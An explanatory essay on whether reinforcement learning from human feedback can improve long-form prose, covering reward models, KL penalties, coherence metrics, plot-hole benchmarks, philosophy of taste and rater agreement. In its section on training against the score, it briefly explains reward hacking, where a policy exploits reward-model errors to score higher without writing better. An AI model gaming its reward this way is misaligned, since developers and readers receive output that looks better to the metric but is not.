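# Can reinforcement learning from human feedback improve the quality of long-form prose?

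## How human ratings become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. People compare texts the model has produced, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce texts that the second model predicts people will prefer. AI developers use RLHF for qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as helpfulness or tone. Prose quality (how good a text is as writing, beyond being correct, on topic and grammatical) seems to be another such quality, so RLHF is an obvious candidate for improving language models' essays, reports and stories.

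Suppose a widow in a story lays two plates for supper and then puts one back. A good writer might stop there. A weaker draft adds that loneliness washed over her like a wave, which uses a worn metaphor to explain a feeling the reader has already had. Literary readers made similar complaints about ChatGPT's passages in an experiment by Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon. ChatGPT and 28 writers, most of them with or studying for a master's degree in creative writing, imitated well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words, and readers chose between the passages in pairs. Revista Bula's *ChatGPT aprendeu a imitar Haruki Murakami, Salman Rushdie e Kazuo Ishiguro* reports that literary readers had an estimated 19.3% chance of preferring ChatGPT's passage for quality, compared with 62.1% for university-educated readers without literary training. After further training on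 the imitated authors' books, the literary readers' figure rose to 57.8%, so the weakness was in how the model wrote by default rather than a hard limit of the technology.

There is a gap between the long-form prose that skilled readers want and what models write by default. It involves more than worn metaphors. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) found in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* that frontier models in conversation overuse constructions that slow readers down, such as nouns used as verbs, though the effects were smaller in essays. The gap also changes between releases. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that, according to Anthropic, testers found that Claude Fable 5.2 communicates more clearly than earlier Fable models.

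### From comparisons to a score

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards outputs that earn higher rewards. A person could supply every reward, but Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, judged this impractical for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Instead they fitted a reward function to a much smaller set of human judgements and used it to train the system. They worked on control tasks, and Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to large language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*.

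Human ratings are usually preference comparisons, in which a rater sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. Ziegler and colleagues found in early trials that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Raters often rank several outputs at once, which lets them read the prompt once for many comparisons. Ranking nine outputs, for example, yields 36 pairs.

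A reward model then learns from the pairs. It is typically a language model whose last layer, the one that predicts the next word, has given way to a layer that puts out a single number r for any prompt and text. The link between these numbers and people's choices is a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, which Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of a course on RLHF, calls the backbone of reward modelling:

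P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If texts A and B have equal scores, raters choose each one half the time. If A scores 1 point higher, they choose A 73% of the time, and if it scores 2 points higher, 88%.

Fitting the reward model works in the opposite direction, inferring scores from choices. For each recorded choice, the loss is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). The loss is 0.13 if the model scored the chosen text 2 points above the other, and 2.13 if it scored the chosen text 2 points below. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total loss over thousands of pairs.

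Only differences between scores enter the formula, so a score of 5 means nothing by itself. The size of a difference reflects how often raters choose A, not how much better they think it is. If nine raters in ten find A very slightly clearer, A scores 2.2 points higher. If six in ten think A is a masterpiece and the other four can't stand it, A scores only 0.4 points higher.

The formula also places every text on a single scale. If A scores 1 point higher than B, and B scores 1 point higher than C, then A scores 2 points higher than C, and the formula predicts that raters will choose A over C 88% of the time. Real preferences may not fit such a scale. Lambert points out that they drift during labelling, depend on how the question is framed, can be circular when the choice is complex, and have several dimensions that the score reduces to one. For an essay, those dimensions would include at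 least the argument, the structure and the sentences, and a reader could easily prefer one essay for its argument and another for its sentences.

### Training against the score

The language model being trained is called the policy, written π. It writes a text y for a prompt x, the reward model scores the finished text, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of texts that score well. The standard setup gives one score for the whole text. This matters little for a two-sentence summary, but with a forty-paragraph report it takes the algorithm many attempts to identify which paragraphs contributed to the score.

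The policy does not chase the score alone. Training maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

which for a single text comes to the reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

The first term is the reward-model score, averaged over what the policy writes. The second is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here π_ref is a frozen copy of the model that training started from, the logarithm measures how much likelier a text is under the policy than under that copy, and β sets how strongly the penalty counts. With β at 0.1, a text that has become ten times likelier loses 0.23 points.

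*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy exploring, which stops it collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps the policy's texts similar to those the reward model was trained on. The second reason matters because reward models make errors, and a policy whose texts differ enough from the training texts can use those errors to raise its score without writing any better. This problem is called overoptimisation, or reward hacking.

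In their style experiments, Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, while raters judged the style of each continuation. Coherence, meaning that the parts of a text fit together into a consistent whole that readers can follow, therefore came largely from the starting model rather than from the ratings.

The objective has an exact solution. The best possible policy takes the starting model's probability for each text, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the starting model writes A and B equally often and raters choose A 73% of the time, which corresponds to a 1-point lead in score. At β = 1, the best policy writes A 73% of the time when it writes one of the two. At β = 0.1, it writes A about 22,000 times for every B. A low β therefore turns a modest majority among raters into near-certainty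 in the output. The multiplication also only reweights texts that the starting model had some chance of writing, so an excellent essay that it was very unlikely to write needs a very high score to appear.

Real training only approximates this ideal. Developers can also collect comparisons of the new policy's outputs, refit the reward model and repeat the procedure.

### Rewards that do not come from raters

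Much of today's reinforcement learning uses verifiable rewards instead of human comparisons. These rewards come from mechanical checks, such as unit tests for code or known answers in mathematics. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) write in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that such rewards have become the standard because they sustain much longer training than preference models do. Stories have no such check, which *StoryAlign* (2026) attributes to the lack of any standard solution and the subjectivity of the task.

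For tasks that no program can check, developers often use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade or compare texts. The judge may work from a rubric, a written list of criteria. Baldo and colleagues object that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include. They argue that preference models remain valuable for tasks like creative writing because they can pick up qualities that are hard to put into words. This is much the same as the original argument for RLHF, made before the rest of the field moved on to checkable answers.

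### Why prose looked like a good case

A language model first learns by predicting the next word of existing text. Stiennon and colleagues describe three problems with this as a way of learning to write well. The training objective does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice between two synonyms. It also pushes the model to imitate bad human examples as well as good ones. Finally, a model that has only learned to continue human text can get worse as it continues its own. This last problem grows with length, and the researchers expected their method to be "particularly important for generating long samples".

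Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) make the more general argument in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They assume that a model can learn users' intentions accurately enough, even when those intentions are hard to define formally, and that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. If both assumptions hold, people can train a model to do things they could not do themselves. Lambert illustrates the second assumption with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each written by a different model. Almost anyone can say which they like better, including people who would struggle to write either.

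Prose seems to fit the second assumption well, since there are far more good readers than good writers. But Leike and colleagues had already seen that length causes difficulty. In one of their examples, an agent writes a fantasy novel, and providing a reward would be very difficult and expensive because the user would have to read the whole book. Judging a novel may be easier than writing one, but it would still take far too long to do thousands of times. They proposed that other models help the reader by summarising the plot, tracking the characters and assessing the flow of the prose.

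AI developers still pay for literary judgement. The screenwriter Robin Palmer spends 30 hours a week teaching chatbots creative writing through the recruiting company Mercor. She told CBS News, in *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*, that she looks at whether a piece's structure works, how good the characterisation is, and whether the transitions are clunky.

### The early results

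The first experiments used very short texts. Ziegler and colleagues gave a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 an excerpt from a book and had it write 24 more tokens (words or pieces of words). They used 5,000 human comparisons to train it to continue in a vividly descriptive style, and raters preferred its continuations to the untuned model's 86% of the time. Their summarising models did less well, mostly copying whole sentences from the source, possibly because some raters used copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate.

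Stiennon and colleagues returned to summarisation a year later and put much more effort into the raters. They wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often raters agreed with the researchers, which was 77% of the time. The task was to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, and a good summary conveyed the post faithfully to someone who could not read it. The team released 64,832 comparisons.

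The usual automatic measure of a summary at the time was ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases it shares with a human-written summary. The experiment used human choices instead. Raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size trained only to imitate. Part of the advantage came from length, because the feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the preference by about five points, but raters still chose summaries from the larger feedback-trained model, with 6.7 billion parameters, over the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

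ROUGE, which measures word overlap, became less useful as the summaries improved. It matched raters' choices about 57% of the time on summaries from the imitation-trained models and about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the feedback-trained model. This is good evidence that raters' choices contained information about quality that word overlap missed, but only for texts of a sentence or two with a fairly clear purpose.

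Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from one task to nearly anything a customer might ask. Their model, InstructGPT, started from OpenAI's GPT-3. About 40 contractors, whom the team chose by a screening test, did the human work:

- They wrote model answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate these on a set of about 13,000 prompts.
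- They ranked between four and nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and a 6-billion-parameter reward model learned from the rankings.
- The policy then trained against the reward model on about 31,000 further prompts, under a KL penalty. The main version had an extra term that rewarded it for still predicting ordinary text well, because training on the score alone had damaged its performance on some standard language tests.

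Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Labellers agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. Those who had not contributed to the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had not merely fitted the tastes of the labellers who trained it.

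Open-ended generation was by far the largest category, at 45.6% of the prompts, and one of the example prompts is a request for a short story about a bear who goes to the beach. Labellers gave each output an overall quality score from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes-or-no questions, such as whether it followed the instruction, made up facts or gave harmful advice, but none of these questions concerned style or structure. GPT-3 often failed to do what the user asked, and labellers will prefer a model that does the task to one that doesn't, however well either writes. The 85% is therefore strong evidence that RLHF made the model more useful, but only weak evidence about its prose.

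### What has to hold for long-form prose

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) groups the method's problems by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model or the policy. The case for using RLHF to narrow the gap can be laid out in a similar way. Its first two premises are about the feedback, the next two are about the reward model and the policy, and the fifth is about how to tell whether the method worked.

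1. **Readers share enough of a standard.** If skilled readers split evenly over which of two essays is better, their comparisons contain nothing for a reward model to learn. If they split into camps, it learns a compromise that may suit neither.
2. **Raters can apply that standard to long texts.** They have to read both texts to the end, remember the first while judging the second, and notice when page nine contradicts page two, usually for an hourly wage or a fee per comparison.
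3. **A reward model can learn the standard from their choices.** It might instead learn something simpler that tends to accompany good writing in the training pairs, such as length.
4. **Training on the score keeps its meaning.** A reward model may rank ordinary drafts correctly and still give high marks to the strange ones that a policy finds after many thousands of attempts.
5. **People can measure the improvement.** This takes a test other than the reward model's own score, and one that separates better writing from writing that is merely longer, more obedient or more familiar.

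## What coherence and prose quality mean

A rater who picks the better of two essays gives one answer, but "which is better?" is really several questions. At least six qualities could lie behind the choice:

- Cohesion is the linking of neighbouring sentences, through repeated nouns, pronouns and connectives such as "therefore".
- Coherence, unlike cohesion, is a property of the whole text.
- Sense-making means that a reader can state what the text claims or tells, and that it still holds up on reflection.
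- Ease of reading is how little effort the text takes, which psychologists can estimate from reading times, for example.
- Style is the choice of words, rhythms and sentence shapes, as distinct from what they convey.
- Literary merit is whatever makes a text worth reading again. It is the vaguest of the six.

The linguist Tanya Reinhart proposed in 1980 that the sentences of a coherent text are connected, consistent with each other and relevant. *SNaC* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) based a list of coherence errors on these conditions. On Reinhart's account, cohesion, the connection between sentences, is one part of coherence, so a text can be cohesive but inconsistent and irrelevant.

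All six differ from correctness, helpfulness and being liked. *BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) examined language models' summaries of a novel. Claude 2 gave one character the wrong mother, an error that someone who read only the summary could not have noticed. GPT-4 described his parentage correctly in one place and wrongly in another, which is incoherent as well as incorrect. A table of tyre pressures helps a driver but contains no prose to judge. People also like texts for reasons that have little to do with the writing, such as agreeing with the content.

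### Three passages

Three invented passages show how far these qualities can come apart. The first is about cities:

> People shape the cities they live in. They bring needs with them, and those needs change over time. As the needs change, the city has to find new ways of meeting them. Those new ways shape its people in turn, and so to understand a city is to understand change.

The passage is cohesive because each sentence repeats a word from the one before. It is also easy to read, and nothing in it is false. But it fails on sense-making, because it could describe almost any city and probably wouldn't change what a reader does or expects.

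The second is a story about a lighthouse keeper:

> Marta lost her hearing to a fever when she was six. At thirty she took over the lighthouse, and her brother brought her food by boat. One night the boat did not come, so she lit the lamp early. Towards dawn her brother called from the rocks, and she heard him over the wind.

The sentences are clear and well linked, and each describes a definite event, but the story fails as a whole because its ending contradicts its opening. The contradiction is easy to see in a four-sentence story, though many readers would miss it if 9,000 words separated the fever from the rocks.

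The third is about a shopkeeper who sold string:

> My father sold string in the years before he sold the shop. If he thought a customer's parcel was too small for its knot, he told them that people no longer post anything they would mind losing. I have his scissors, and I have posted nothing since.

Suppose that experienced readers admire this passage and hurried ones give up on it. In the long sentence, the reader has to wait for "string" and then for "opinion". The passage never mentions the father's death, so the reader has to infer it from the scissors and the word "since". The passage is coherent and has definite content, but it takes effort to read. A hurried rater could easily prefer the city passage, though a literary editor probably would not.

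How much each quality matters also depends on the kind of text. In *UniCreative*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) treat coherence over a long narrative and expressiveness in a short piece as competing demands. Their training method penalises a model for starting a long story without a plan. It also penalises planning a short piece, such as a poem or a greeting, where they think an outline stifles spontaneity.

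### The entity grid

Researchers have found coherence easier to measure than style or merit, and they began with the links between sentences. Barzilay and Lapata (2008), in *Modeling Local Coherence*, reduced a text to a grid with a row for each sentence and a column for each person or thing it mentions. A cell holds S if the entity is a subject in that sentence, O if it is an object, X if it has some other role, and a dash if it is absent. An entity with two roles in one sentence gets the higher one, with S above O and O above X. For four entities in the lighthouse story, the grid is:

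| Sentence | Marta | brother | boat | lighthouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | – | – | – |
| 2 | S | S | X | O |
| 3 | S | – | S | – |
| 4 | S | S | – | – |

The next step is to count how each entity's role changes or stays the same from one sentence to the next. Four columns with three steps each make 12 transitions. Marta stays a subject three times, so the transition [S S] has a probability of 3/12, or 0.25. The brother and the boat each drop out once after being subjects, so [S –] has a probability of 2/12, or 0.17. The full list of probabilities describes the text, and a program learns how much weight to give each one.

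In this view, coherent texts keep mentioning a few entities and put them in prominent positions. If the story's second sentence came first, the boat's column would read X – S –, and the text would lose the link between the boat that brings food and the boat that does not come.

To train the program, Barzilay and Lapata took newspaper reports about earthquakes and official reports of aviation accidents, about ten or eleven sentences long on average, and shuffled their sentences. The program learned from pairs of texts, much as a reward model does, but the original was always the preferred text, so no rater had to choose. On new pairs, it ranked the original above the shuffled version 87.2% of the time for earthquakes and 90.4% for accidents, compared with 50% for guessing. When they trained it on one kind of report and tested it on the other, its accuracy fell to between 67% and 70%, so some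 of what it had learned was specific to one kind of report rather than coherence in general.

The grid also doesn't record meaning. If Marta had lost her sense of smell instead of her hearing, the story would be consistent, but these four columns would be the same. The city passage would probably score well too, since its sentences repeatedly mention people, needs and the city.

### Marking the errors

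A different approach is to have people mark each place where a text stops making sense. Goyal and colleagues did this for model-written summaries of books and film scripts. The summaries were typically 35 to 40 sentences long. They first had three crowdworkers rate the coherence of each summary from 1 to 5. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of rater agreement that is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance, was only 0.19. It had been 0.48 for short news summaries.

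They then broke the task up by having annotators read two to four sentences at a time, mark any faulty passage and name the fault. The main faults were a character who appears without introduction, a reference to something the summary has not mentioned, an abrupt change of scene, and a contradiction. In a summary of *A Tale of Two Cities*, for example, Mr Darnay is on trial for treason before the reader has heard of him.

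With this method, crowdworkers' agreement on whether a sentence contained a coherence error was 0.59, and 0.69 for the short segments. Answering a yes-or-no question about three sentences is easier than rating forty sentences on a five-point scale. That probably doesn't fully explain the higher agreement, because converting the news ratings to yes or no left agreement on them almost unchanged, at 0.49.

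The marks also helped show what the overall ratings had measured. Raters were asked about coherence, but their ratings fell slightly more with the number of language errors, such as bad grammar and repetition (a correlation of −0.34), than with the number of coherence errors (−0.26). Abrupt changes of scene had almost no effect. Neither correlation is strong, but raters seem to have let the quality of the language stand in for coherence.

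Annotators marked about 30 coherence errors in each summary, but individual annotators still missed many. Of the words that at least one crowdworker marked as part of a contradiction, a second crowdworker marked only 14%, or 23% after allowing for differences in where the marking began and ended. The error categories may also not apply to other kinds of writing. In stories that GPT-3 had made up freely, Goyal and colleagues found almost no unexplained characters or sudden scene changes, and the main fault was repetition.

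Chang and colleagues turned this kind of marking into a score. Four proofreaders read GPT-4's summaries of 100 recently published books, marked whatever confused them and wrote down the question it raised. Next to a sentence about a mysterious man, for instance, one of them asked who he was. The 1,193 annotations fell into eight types. Missing information about people, events or motives was the most common problem, and contradictions affected only about 1% of sentences. GPT-4 then took over the marking, with definitions and examples to guide it, and checked one sentence at a time:

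BooookScore = sentences without an error / all sentences

Reviewers accepted 78.2% of GPT-4's marks and 79.7% of the proofreaders', so the model wrongly marked errors about as often as people did. Nobody measured how many errors either had missed. The score also gives every error the same weight. If the lighthouse story had forty sentences and only the last was faulty, it would score 97.5%, even though its ending made no sense.

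The same study offers some evidence that coherence and preference are different things. GPT-4 had written its summaries either by merging summaries of separate chunks or by updating one running summary as it went through the book. The proofreaders marked no errors in 89.4% of sentences in the merged summaries and 82.1% in the updated ones. When they compared the two directly, they preferred the updated summaries for their level of detail, by 83% to 11%, but preferred the merged ones overall by only 54% to 44%. Some of them tolerated incoherence to get more detail.

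### Plot holes

The contradiction in the lighthouse story is what Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, call a continuity error. They give a formal definition. Let F be the set of statements that are true in a story f, and φ one of those statements. Then φ is a continuity error if

isTrue(f, F without φ) ⇒ isTrue(f, not φ)

In words, the rest of the story implies that φ is false. If φ is "Marta heard her brother", the rest of the story implies that she could not have. This inference relies on outside knowledge that people who have lost their hearing do not hear shouts over the wind, so a fuller version of the definition adds readers' beliefs to the premises. If φ is instead "Marta lost her hearing", the rest implies that she did not. The definition can therefore establish that two statements conflict, but not which of them is the mistake.

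FlawedFictions is a benchmark of 414 stories, averaging 731 words, half of which contain a planted contradiction. To plant one, Ahuja and colleagues took a fact from a story's first act, had a language model rewrite the story as if the opposite were true, and joined the original first act to the rewritten remainder. People then checked that the result contradicted itself. English undergraduates could tell whether a story had a contradiction 76% of the time, and so could the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a further 200 stories, averaging 2,703 words, the best model scored 61%, where guessing would give about 50%. The models date from early 2025 or before, so these figures don't show what current models can do, but the drop with length is informative. The benchmark tests only for contradictions, so a dull or pointless story passes if it is consistent.

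*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) introduces a successor, ConStory-Bench, which measures the errors models make in their own stories instead of planted errors. It has 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. An LLM judge searches each story for 19 kinds of contradiction and quotes the text as evidence for each one it finds. GPT-5 averaged 0.113 errors per 10,000 words, or about one per 88,000 words, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.520 per 10,000.

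Later counts are much higher than these. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) adapted the benchmark and found about 8 contradictions per 10,000 words when GPT-5.6 Luna wrote a story in one go, and about 9 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Counting each kind of contradiction only once per story, as the original benchmark's code does, still gave 5.4 and 6.2. The counts probably depend heavily on the judge and the set-up, since it is hard to believe that GPT-5.6 Luna contradicts itself nearly fifty times as often as GPT-5 did. If so, they are useful for comparing systems within one study but not much use across studies.

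Wan and Chen also found that the measure becomes unreliable as stories get longer. For an early version of their own writing system, the number of reported errors per 10,000 words fell by roughly 40% between stories of 20,000 and 50,000 words, and by about as much again at 100,000. The number fell because the judge listed a smaller share of the contradictions in longer stories, not because the writing had improved. To correct for this, they have the judge report only contradictions that appear in roughly the last 10,000 words, using all the earlier text as evidence.

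### Why a flaw in a long text is hard to locate

A checker can detect a wrong answer to a sum by comparing it with the right one, but detecting a contradiction requires comparing at least two parts of a text, each of which may be fine by itself. The four sentences of the lighthouse story form 6 pairs, while the 600 sentences of a 10,000-word story form 179,700. Some contradictions appear only when a reader puts three or more statements together.

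Even checking every pair of sentences would not be enough. Ahuja and colleagues tried a program that did this, and it correctly judged whether a story had an error only 53% of the time and hardly ever located the error correctly. Sentences that clash in isolation may be consistent in context. In one of their fairy tales, a dragon begins a year-long sleep, his brothers wake him, and he chases a prince. A model's summary left out the waking, which made the sleep and the chase contradictory.

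Whether an omission of this kind is a flaw also depends on the reader. Goyal and colleagues' annotators often disagreed about missing references because they had different ideas of how much a summary needs to explain. An apparent contradiction may also be intentional. Some models in the FlawedFictions tests reported a plot hole when a character was only bluffing, and a novelist might let Marta hear her brother because he has drowned and she is imagining him. Other flaws, such as an argument that slowly changes its subject over twenty pages, can't be traced to any single sentence.

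Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) say in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* that the main obstacle to training on long answers is the difficulty of defining what separates a good one from a bad one. Contradictions are fairly easy to define and the difficulty is mostly in finding them, but there isn't yet a good definition of what makes an essay pointless or meandering.

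### Whether quality is a single scale

A reward model gives each text a single score, so it has to set how far good style can make up for incoherence. People have long disputed whether such questions have right answers. David Hume begins *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) by observing that everyone praises elegance and simplicity in writing and condemns affectation, but that critics find they meant different things by these words when they discuss particular works. He then describes a view he wants to resist, which holds that taste is a feeling, that a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, and that a thousand different feelings about the same poem are therefore all equally right.

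Hume accepts that beauty is not a property of objects, but he argues that objects have properties that tend to produce certain feelings, and that some people detect these properties better than others. He illustrates this with a story from *Don Quixote*, in which two men taste wine from a barrel. Both call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

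Hume says good judges have sound sense, a delicate taste, practice, wide experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice, and that their joint verdict is the standard of taste. He argues that whether someone has practice or good sense is a question of fact, which people can debate with evidence. This is his answer to the objection that the standard is circular because we can recognise good judges only by their liking good books. He also expects judges to reread a work, because of the "flutter or hurry of thought" in a first reading, and to hold all its parts in mind and compare them, requirements that few paid comparisons would meet.

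His argument works well for coherence. A reader who objects to the lighthouse story can point to "lost her hearing" and "heard", which are as good evidence as the key and the thong. The argument is less convincing for literary merit. An admirer of the string passage can show how its last sentence answers the father's opinion about the post, but another reader can see the connection and still not like the passage.

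Hume's position is closer to a partial ranking of books than to a single order that good judges would share. Milton stands firmly above a minor poet like John Ogilby, but many other pairs have no fixed order. Hume thinks that Ariosto, the Italian poet, pleases readers despite his incoherent stories because his other strengths outweigh them. He also thinks that a reader may reasonably prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and that no standard can decide between such preferences. A reward model scores all texts on a single scale, so it cannot represent a partial ranking.

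The literary theorist Barbara Herrnstein Smith rejects even the partial ranking. In *Contingencies of Value* (1988), which discusses Hume, she argues that all value is contingent and varies with readers' needs and circumstances. Her own judgement of Shakespeare's sonnets changed as her life did. On this view, experienced critics agree because they have similar educations and read for similar purposes, and no independent fact about the work could prove them right.

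Hume and Smith can both explain agreement among critics, so agreement alone would not show which of the two is right. RLHF can work in either case, because a reward model needs raters who agree, whatever the reason. But the reason affects what the model learns. If Hume is right, careful and practised raters can teach it something about good writing in general, and if Smith is right, they can teach it only what readers like themselves want.

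## How far readers agree on which text is better

A reward model can learn a standard from preference comparisons only if raters tend to make the same choices. The simplest measure of this is raw agreement, the share of pairs on which two raters pick the same text. Raw agreement flatters the raters, because two people who choose at random will still agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

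κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two raters agree on 65% of pairs, and each picks the left-hand text half the time. They would agree on 50% by chance, so kappa is (0.65 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.30, which means their agreement is 30% of the way from chance to perfect. Fleiss' kappa serves the same purpose for three or more raters, and weighted kappas give partial credit when raters choose nearby points on a scale.

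Kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when raters give the same answer most of the time. If two raters each answer yes 90% of the time, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, so a raw agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17.

### Summaries, chat answers and fiction

The labellers who compared short Reddit summaries for Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other 72% of the time, which is a kappa of about 0.44 if they chose each option equally often. The researchers agreed with each other only slightly more often, at 73%. Agreement varied more with the difficulty of the pair. Researchers agreed on about 65% of pairs when both summaries came from the same trained model, and on about 80% when one came from a weaker model and the other from a person.

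InstructGPT's labellers agreed about as often as these summary labellers did, although their tasks were much more varied. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that InstructGPT's screening test favoured people who agreed with the researchers, so unscreened raters would probably have agreed less. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports weighted kappas of 0.27 and 0.39 for two other large collections of chat answers.

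Agreement about fiction depends heavily on who is reading. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), which compared human and machine imitations of well-known writers, measured agreement separately for 28 readers trained in creative writing and 516 university-educated readers without that training. On writing quality, the trained readers' kappa was 0.41 for passages from ordinary models and 0.67 for passages from models further trained on the imitated writers' books. The other readers' kappas were 0.08 and 0.12. If readers chose each option equally often, these kappas correspond to raw agreement of about 70% and 84% for the trained readers, and 54% and 56% for the others.

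As a group, the untrained readers clearly favoured the ordinary models' passages over the human ones. Two readers who each lean slightly the same way will often disagree on a particular pair, but a shared preference becomes clear across thousands of choices. A reward model trained on enough of those choices would learn that preference and reward roughly the prose that models already write by default, which the trained readers strongly disliked.

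### Carelessness, unclear tasks and taste

Some disagreement comes from carelessness. A rater may skim, miss a contradiction or click on the wrong text. Extra votes help because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out.

Other disagreements arise because the task is underspecified. If a user asks for "something about my grandmother for Friday", one rater may imagine a eulogy and another a birthday toast, and each is right to prefer the text that fits the occasion they imagined. A clearer prompt would resolve this disagreement. Neither remedy works when two attentive readers understand the task the same way but like different writing.

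Researchers cannot tell why judgements vary if they collect only one vote per pair of texts. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that repeated judgements let them estimate how much of the variation comes from ambiguous items, raters' stable tendencies, differences between groups or changes of context.

Without such data, the evidence is indirect. When Stiennon's researchers discussed their comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. This suggests that they had mostly missed things or read the task differently, although people also give way to one another in discussion. Taking the majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. That is about what we would expect if people split 83 to 17 on every pair, whether the 17% were careless or had different taste. A majority vote can therefore establish what most raters prefer,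 but it doesn't show that the others made a mistake.

Zhang and colleagues tried to identify the causes by reading the divided pairs. They used MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs of chat answers with four raters each, and HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. They counted a pair as divided if raters chose different winners, unless nobody had more than a slight preference. By this definition, raters were divided on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The causes fell into ten categories in four classes:

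| Class | Category | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
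| Refusals | Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Invented facts, broken output and mistakes | 14% | 24% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. Aesthetic taste is the cause when, for example, two recipes for refried beans imitate Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky" and neither is wrong, but readers disagree about which is funnier.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than mistakes. The table only partly supports this. Three of the researchers labelled the same examples independently, and their agreement about the causes was moderate, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. A pair may also differ in length without that difference causing the split. One rater may want more detail, while another hasn't read either answer closely and assumes the longer one is more thorough. Still, errors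 were a factor in at most a quarter of the divided pairs, which makes it unlikely that disagreement is mostly noise around a right answer.

Some evidence suggests that readers' tastes in fiction differ systematically. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) collected 101 people's ratings of 1,471 stories from five earlier studies. They described each story by 17 measurable features, such as sentence length, changes of mood and a coherence score based on the entity grid, and trained a separate model to predict each reader's preferences. They then grouped readers by the features that mattered most in their models. The choices of one group, mainly lay readers, depended more on readability, vocabulary and sentence structure, while those of the other, mainly critics and writers, depended more on the range of themes, the rhythm of the sentences and the emotional course of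 the story.

Random errors would be unlikely to divide readers by expertise. But the lay readers and the experts rated different stories, so some of the difference may come from the stories rather than the readers. The imitation experiment is better evidence because both groups judged passages written for the same prompts and still had opposite preferences.

### Experts who change their minds

Even one expert may not have a fixed standard. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts who scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. When experts scored some proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, while 37.5% had risen by a point and 25% had fallen by a point. All three figures are multiples of one eighth, so the sample may have been very small. A one-point change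 is also modest, though it is enough to reverse a comparison between two proposals of similar quality.

Lin and colleagues also tried to make a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, give the same scores as each expert. They edited the model using a description of the expert's professional background, and then added the criteria the expert claimed to use. Adding the criteria made the model less accurate for seven of the nine experts. One explanation is that experts rely on knowledge they can't put into words. Another is that they wrote down their criteria after scoring, and may have described a tidier process than the one they followed.

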